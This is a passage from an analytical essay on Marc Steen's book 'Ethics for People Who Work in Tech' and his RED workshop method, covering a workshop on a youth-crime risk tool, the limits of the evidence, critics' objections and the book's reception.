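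The fourth project started from an existing tool, the Multi-Agency Vulnerability Assessment Support Tool (MAVAST), which helps professionals judge whether a person is vulnerable to violent radicalisation. The team wanted to reuse parts of it to assess the risk that young people would slide into "subversive" crime, which mixes legal and illegal business and involves people from companies or public administration. The users would be regional centres where police, prosecutors, municipalities and youth services share information.

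MAVAST's developers had already made a careful choice not to give a numerical score, and the team intended to keep it that way. The tool displays the indicators behind an assessment, including the missing ones, so that professionals have to interpret them rather than defer to a number.

When the participants discussed consequences, the obvious benefit was that fewer young people would end up in crime. This led them to ask how the tool would achieve that. It might identify vulnerable people so that somebody could offer them support, or potential perpetrators so that the police could stop or arrest them. The team hadn't decided which purpose it had, and the organisations in a regional centre might well disagree about it.

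The answer affects almost every later choice. A false alarm may mean an unnecessary visit from a youth worker if the aim is support, but it may put an innocent teenager under police suspicion if the aim is repression. The aim also affects who should see the results and whether the young person should know about them. The workshop did more than the steering-wheel image implies, because the team found that it had not agreed on the project's aim.

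The participants also saw that assessing a risk is useful only if someone has the money and skills to act on it. Otherwise the tool would give its users an illusion of control. They planned to ask their stakeholders about the underlying assumptions and ways to align their goals. Steen and colleagues don't report what came of those conversations.

### Limits of the evidence

Four workshops can show that a short discussion of ethics sometimes leads to a good question. Steen and colleagues claim a little more than this when they contrast RED with methods that people associate with abstract talk and stifled innovation. They didn't test any other method, and they had no comparison group. The team in the fourth workshop might have discovered its confusion in an hour with any curious outsider, especially as RED's opening question is what problem the project aims to solve. To find out what the four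 perspectives add, researchers could give some teams the full workshop and others only a facilitator and that question.

The participants were also unusually favourable. The researchers ran the workshops with colleagues who already trusted them, and picked projects they expected to benefit. Nobody from the police took part, and neither did any citizens, which is a serious omission for someone who thinks that people construct morality together. Steen and colleagues acknowledge that RED needs further development to include stakeholders, which would raise new questions about power.

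The researchers also didn't measure effects on the finished products. The projects were still under way, and the researchers note that it would be hard to isolate the effect of one method because so many things influence an innovation project. The study therefore covers the identification of issues and a first discussion within the team, but not dialogue with outsiders or small-scale tests of decisions.

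Steen and colleagues warn that RED could become "a shallow exercise" if facilitators don't make room for open-minded reflection. They also admit the irony of using a rapid method for something that needs time. They chose the name to appeal to people used to rapid prototyping, and they intend the workshop as an "appetizer" for longer deliberation. A team that held one session and stopped there could easily slip into ethics washing, making a show of ethics to look responsible.

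Steen has kept using RED in a larger form. His 2022 slides recommend it for groups of 4 to 20 people and sessions of one to two hours, and his 2023 slides present it as the three steps themselves, with a canvas for participants to work on. *Ethische aspecten bij het ontwikkelen en toepassen van AI* (Steen, 2024), published in a Dutch justice journal, uses RED as an example of how data scientists, lawyers, civil servants and citizens could discuss the ethics of AI over a series of meetings. This would repair the main omission in 2021, but no controlled trial seems to have followed. On TNO's selected list of his publications, only the 2021 paper has RED in its title.

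A meeting in Rotterdam in September 2023 provides some independent support for the general idea. There, de Kreek and others in a Dutch smart-city project used Steen's definition of doing ethics to examine their own practice. Participants played a game about software that spots heavy objects, such as containers, standing on weak quay walls without a permit. They took the roles of citizens, builders and civil servants, and negotiated how many false alarms and missed containers they would accept. They soon began to ask whether the city needed the software at all, and suggested approaching the container companies about permits instead. As in the MAVAST workshop, discussing practical details led people back to the project's purpose. But this was one session of a different exercise, with players standing in for the real stakeholders.

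### Workers without a budget or authority

The participants in the RED workshops could take their questions to the police or other partners, but many readers of the book can't do anything similar. Rebera quotes Steen's advice on introducing HCD, VSD or RI, "You can allocate budgets to efforts like this", and expects many readers to answer that they don't control any budgets. Even a willing manager may have a contract that specifies what to deliver and by when. Applicants for research grants often have to fix their objectives before they can discuss them with anyone.

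Steen acknowledges the tension between individual action and structural factors. He advises readers to identify the "enablers and barriers" around them, then use the enablers and reduce the barriers. Rebera replies that this is hard for people without job security, and that examples of how to do it would have added a lot to the book.

He also finds a gap in Steen's view that responsibility grows with knowledge. Someone who finishes the book will bear more responsibility but have no more power than before. Steen could reasonably answer that a junior developer's duty is to raise a problem clearly, not to solve it alone. The method helps a little, because a regular agenda item gives the developer a moment to speak and a written record shows who decided to go ahead, though somebody with authority still has to put the item on the agenda.

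### Law and outside pressure

Byford raised a related objection in his interview with Steen. He saw no place in the three steps for legislation, governments and other outside pressures, except perhaps as stakeholders whom a team might invite. Rebera also thinks the book pays too little attention to the relationship between ethics and law. He is particularly concerned that many people who try Steen's approach will meet colleagues who regard ethics as a compliance issue, and he would have liked the book to offer more help with that.

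Steen conceded to Byford that "maybe that's a flaw". He said laws and professional codes do appear in the book, but in scattered places and mainly under duty ethics. He thought he had been reacting against the habit of reducing ethics to data protection.

That explains the book's emphasis, but the emphasis puts the least powerful readers at a disadvantage. A manager can end the discussion when a developer says that a feature is unfair, but has a reason to call a lawyer if the developer says that it may be illegal. People outside a company or government agency depend on the law even more. The organisations that challenged SyRI had no part in its project meetings, and they stopped it by going to court.

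## How reviewers, readers and teachers have received the book

Most published comments on *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* are favourable, but they come largely from people who already worked on technology ethics, who are not the book's intended readers.

### Two endorsements and a review

The warmest praise comes from two philosophers of technology, Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh and Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna. Vallor calls the book "staggeringly clear" and says it takes ethics out of academia and into the places where people design things. She also mentions its exercises for individual professionals and teams. Coeckelbergh likes that Steen asks tech people questions instead of telling them what to do. He recommends the book to them and to "anyone interested in how to integrate ethics into tech projects".

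The publisher prints these endorsements on its page for Steen's book, and nobody expects endorsements to list faults. Both philosophers are also connected to the book. Vallor's work inspired Steen to write it, and Rebera reports that the chapter on relational ethics ends by mentioning several scholars, including Coeckelbergh. The two are well placed to judge whether Steen has explained the philosophy properly, but less able to tell whether a busy software developer would finish the book. In his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Steen introduces Vallor's endorsement as a "book review", which makes it sound more independent than it is.

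Rebera, who works at KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, reviewed the book and considers it a valuable resource for people who are new to ethical questions in technology, and for those who have experience but no overall method. At the end he asks whether it succeeds in supporting people in tech and answers, "I think it does," despite his objections on virtue ethics, workers' power and the law.

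Rebera especially likes the discussion of Responsible Innovation. Steen lists the advantages and difficulties of involving society in a project, then explains the approach's four habits with examples and practical advice. Rebera also thinks Steen's chatty, first-person style could easily have become cloying but didn't.

"This is not a book for scholars," Rebera writes, adding that Steen never meant it to be one. A scholar would notice, for instance, that Steen defines *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for human flourishing, as "living well together", which Rebera calls "at least unusual". This matters little to a designer who wants to know how an app affects people's self-control, though they may be surprised if they go on to read Aristotle.

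### A complaint about books of this kind

*Soup, Then Prayers*, a February 2023 post on the blog third-bit.com, was much harsher. The blogger had just finished "a book on ethics for people who work in tech" and wrote that such books are the reason most people in tech know little about ethics. The blogger thought the author should have been writing for a programmer in their twenties with little background in the humanities who is increasingly troubled by the profession, but that nods to the sociologists Bruno Latour and Sherry Turkle showed that the real audience was other academics.

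The blogger's phrase matches Steen's title, and the post appeared about four months after his book. But the blogger chose not to name the book and said it could be any of a dozen from recent years. The mentions of Latour and Turkle don't identify it either, because many writers on technology cite them. The post is therefore useful as a criticism of the genre but can't count as a review of Steen's book.

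The blogger admits making the same mistake. When teaching dictionaries, which store data in the programming language Python, the blogger used to begin with the theory of how they work. Beginners didn't need it, and the blogger now thinks it was there mainly to reassure any "real" programmer who happened to walk past. Software Carpentry, a project that taught programming to researchers, succeeded after its teachers dropped the clever computer science and taught things that people could use right away. The post's title comes from a church soup kitchen where a worker preferred to feed people first and let them decide afterwards whether to stay for the talking.

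Steen's post on the publisher's website ends with a checklist of seven short items, the three steps and the four perspectives, because "many people like a checklist every now and then". A programmer could use it in a meeting the same day. The book takes longer to get to its methods. Going by Rebera's page references, it discusses Human-Centred Design at around page 150 of 216, although Steen gives some practical suggestions much earlier, such as making room in meetings to question a project's objectives.

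Still, ethics has fewer lessons than Software Carpentry that immediately make the learner's own life easier. A researcher who learns a better way to process data gets home earlier that day, but learning to spot an unfair feature may get a programmer an argument with the project manager and a missed deadline. An author writing about ethics therefore has to give readers some other reason to continue.

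### One book for everyone in tech

Rebera calls the book's target audience "vast", since it runs from data scientists to marketing staff and policy makers. He also asks where "tech" ends, pointing out that a dovetail joint is a technology but Steen isn't addressing carpenters. He thinks the book serves its audience as a whole, but that readers who are directly responsible for ethical or social issues, and have support from senior colleagues, can use much more of Steen's advice than other readers can.

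The blogger wants a book for one kind of reader. An author who writes only for programmers can use examples from code and doesn't have to explain procurement to people who will never buy a system.

But Steen's method gives him a good reason to write for a mixed audience. In his fictional meetings, a lawyer, an interface designer and a client have to discuss the same project. If only the programmer has read about duties and rights, the programmer has to explain them to everyone else before the discussion can start. A common introduction helps, even if each reader also needs advice for their own job. The book would probably serve more of its readers if it included a few pages for each role, especially for people who can't decide how a project is run.

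Byford asked Steen whether he expected teams to do this work themselves or bring in specialists. Steen hoped that readers could do it themselves after finishing the book and following its links to videos, podcasts and other sources. He believes in taking small steps first. This is reasonable for a team's first discussion, but a reader who has to persuade a reluctant client will probably want help.

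Some readers have told Steen that their employer is the bigger obstacle. They argue that someone may understand the book and want to apply it, but work for a listed company that focuses mainly on its quarterly results. In his interview with Ciappelli, Steen called this a good argument and replied that his book is "much about agency" and that the structure of the company matters too.

Byford similarly said that good intentions aren't enough against money and social pressure. Steen answered by returning to hope and the virtues. This may encourage an employee who is hesitating to speak up, but it doesn't resolve the readers' objection, because it gives no reason to expect a company to listen if listening would cost it revenue.

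### How much theory a practitioner needs

In the chapter on relational ethics, Steen writes of one of his own projects, "Without knowing, we did something like relational ethics." Rebera asks why, in that case, readers need the theory at all. Steen's example suggests that a team can pay attention to relationships without first questioning the assumptions of the Enlightenment.

Rebera answers that Steen wants to draw readers into a style of thinking as well as give them a method, and that a little knowledge helps with this. Readers who learn that the picture of people as separate, rational individuals is an assumption feel free to question it, while readers who don't know this may take it for common sense and never think of an alternative.

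The answer convincingly justifies a small amount of theory. Steen's project team may have noticed the relationships by luck, or because one member happened to be good at spotting them. A named perspective gives the next team a reason to look for them deliberately. It also gives a developer words for a worry that might otherwise sound like a matter of taste.

Practitioners may not need all the names in the book. According to Rebera, the chapter on relational ethics covers approaches from four regions of the world, the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas, Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre, the ethics of care, and six scholars who apply relational ideas to technology. The chapter has to treat each of them briefly. Readers who like to follow up references will enjoy this, but a programmer with no background in the humanities could well feel, as the blogger did, that the author is addressing somebody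 else.

In TNO's short workshops, some participants had useful ideas just by answering the facilitators' questions, without studying Aristotle first. A person reading alone has no facilitator and has to learn enough to ask the questions. The theory is therefore most useful to the team member who intends to lead the discussion, and the others could probably start with the checklist.

Addressing Rebera's criticisms would make the book more theoretical. He wants it to deal with objections to virtue ethics, for example, whereas the blogger wants much less philosophy before the practical lessons begin. Steen could hardly satisfy both in a short introductory book. Rebera's additions would make it more accurate, but readers who need practical help soon would take longer to reach it.

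Steen doesn't systematically list the main problems in AI ethics. Rebera defends this choice, arguing that lists are static, while Steen wants readers to look for issues and keep rethinking the solutions. Steen also aims to "upgrade" readers' moral sensitivities so that they notice problems nobody has pointed out to them.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the book came out, gave some support to this defence. A list of issues in the book would have needed new entries almost at once. The four perspectives needed no update, and Steen applied them to ChatGPT the following year. Other people could presumably have done so too, though less easily than Steen.

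A list can still help a beginner who doesn't know what to look for. Steen writes in *Alternative perspectives* that principles such as fairness and transparency are "great" but can remain rather abstract. That is a reason to add examples to a list rather than omit it. Steen does list virtues, and told Ciappelli that the book discusses about 15 of them. A similar list of common issues, with a warning that it is incomplete, would have given newcomers a starting point and still left them to think for themselves.

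### Articles, podcasts and teaching

Steen has done much of the work of spreading the book's ideas himself. In May 2023, *Communications of the ACM* published his *Ethics as a Participatory and Iterative Process*, which cites the book. He also wrote three essays in *Computer Weekly* for people who run IT projects, the first of which ends with a notice that the book is on sale. TNO lists four articles from 2023 in the Dutch IT magazine *AG Connect* and one in *iBestuur*, on how to develop an ethical compass.

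The talks reached a similar audience. Steen spoke at the Big Data Expo in Utrecht in 2022 and 2023, and the publisher links to another talk at Big Data Analytics in London. The last slide of his 2022 talk carried discount codes for the book. All this shows that editors and conference organisers thought his subject would interest their professional audiences, but not how many people read the book or used it at work.

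Steen was also a guest on several podcasts. AIhub shared his conversation with Byford on *The Machine Ethics Podcast* (2023) with its readers. Kevin Macnish interviewed him for *Getting Technology Right*, a podcast for adults interested in technology and its effects. In September 2024, almost two years after publication, Steen appeared on Reid Blackman's *Ethical Machines*, in an episode named after the book. Blackman asked how to make ethics a practice rather than a compliance checklist, so Steen's main idea was still interesting enough for a 42-minute discussion.

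Byford is the closest of these hosts to the readers Steen had in mind, because he has built websites, apps and games and teaches code and design. He thought the three steps sounded like a combination of existing methods, including agile development and design thinking, with the ethical questions made explicit. Steen was happy with the comparison. This familiarity helps design teams, because they can add the questions to meetings they already hold.

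Byford was still reading the book when he published the episode. The part on different types of knowledge, one of the more theoretical passages, had stayed with him so far. At least one person who makes software therefore found some of the theory worthwhile, although Byford also works as an AI ethics consultant and so was already interested in ethics.

In December 2024 Steen wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the book "was well received" and had led to several podcast interviews and scholarly reviews. He doesn't name the reviews. Rebera's review supports Steen's description, but Rebera is a philosopher. A developer's account of using the book on a project would be better evidence of whether it works for its intended readers.

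No university course or company training programme is confirmed to have used the book. Steen told Ciappelli that the Dutch universities of technology in Delft, Eindhoven, Twente and Wageningen all require second-year students to take applied ethics, but he didn't say that any of them had assigned the book. The clearest example of independent use is still the 2023 smart-city meeting in Rotterdam.
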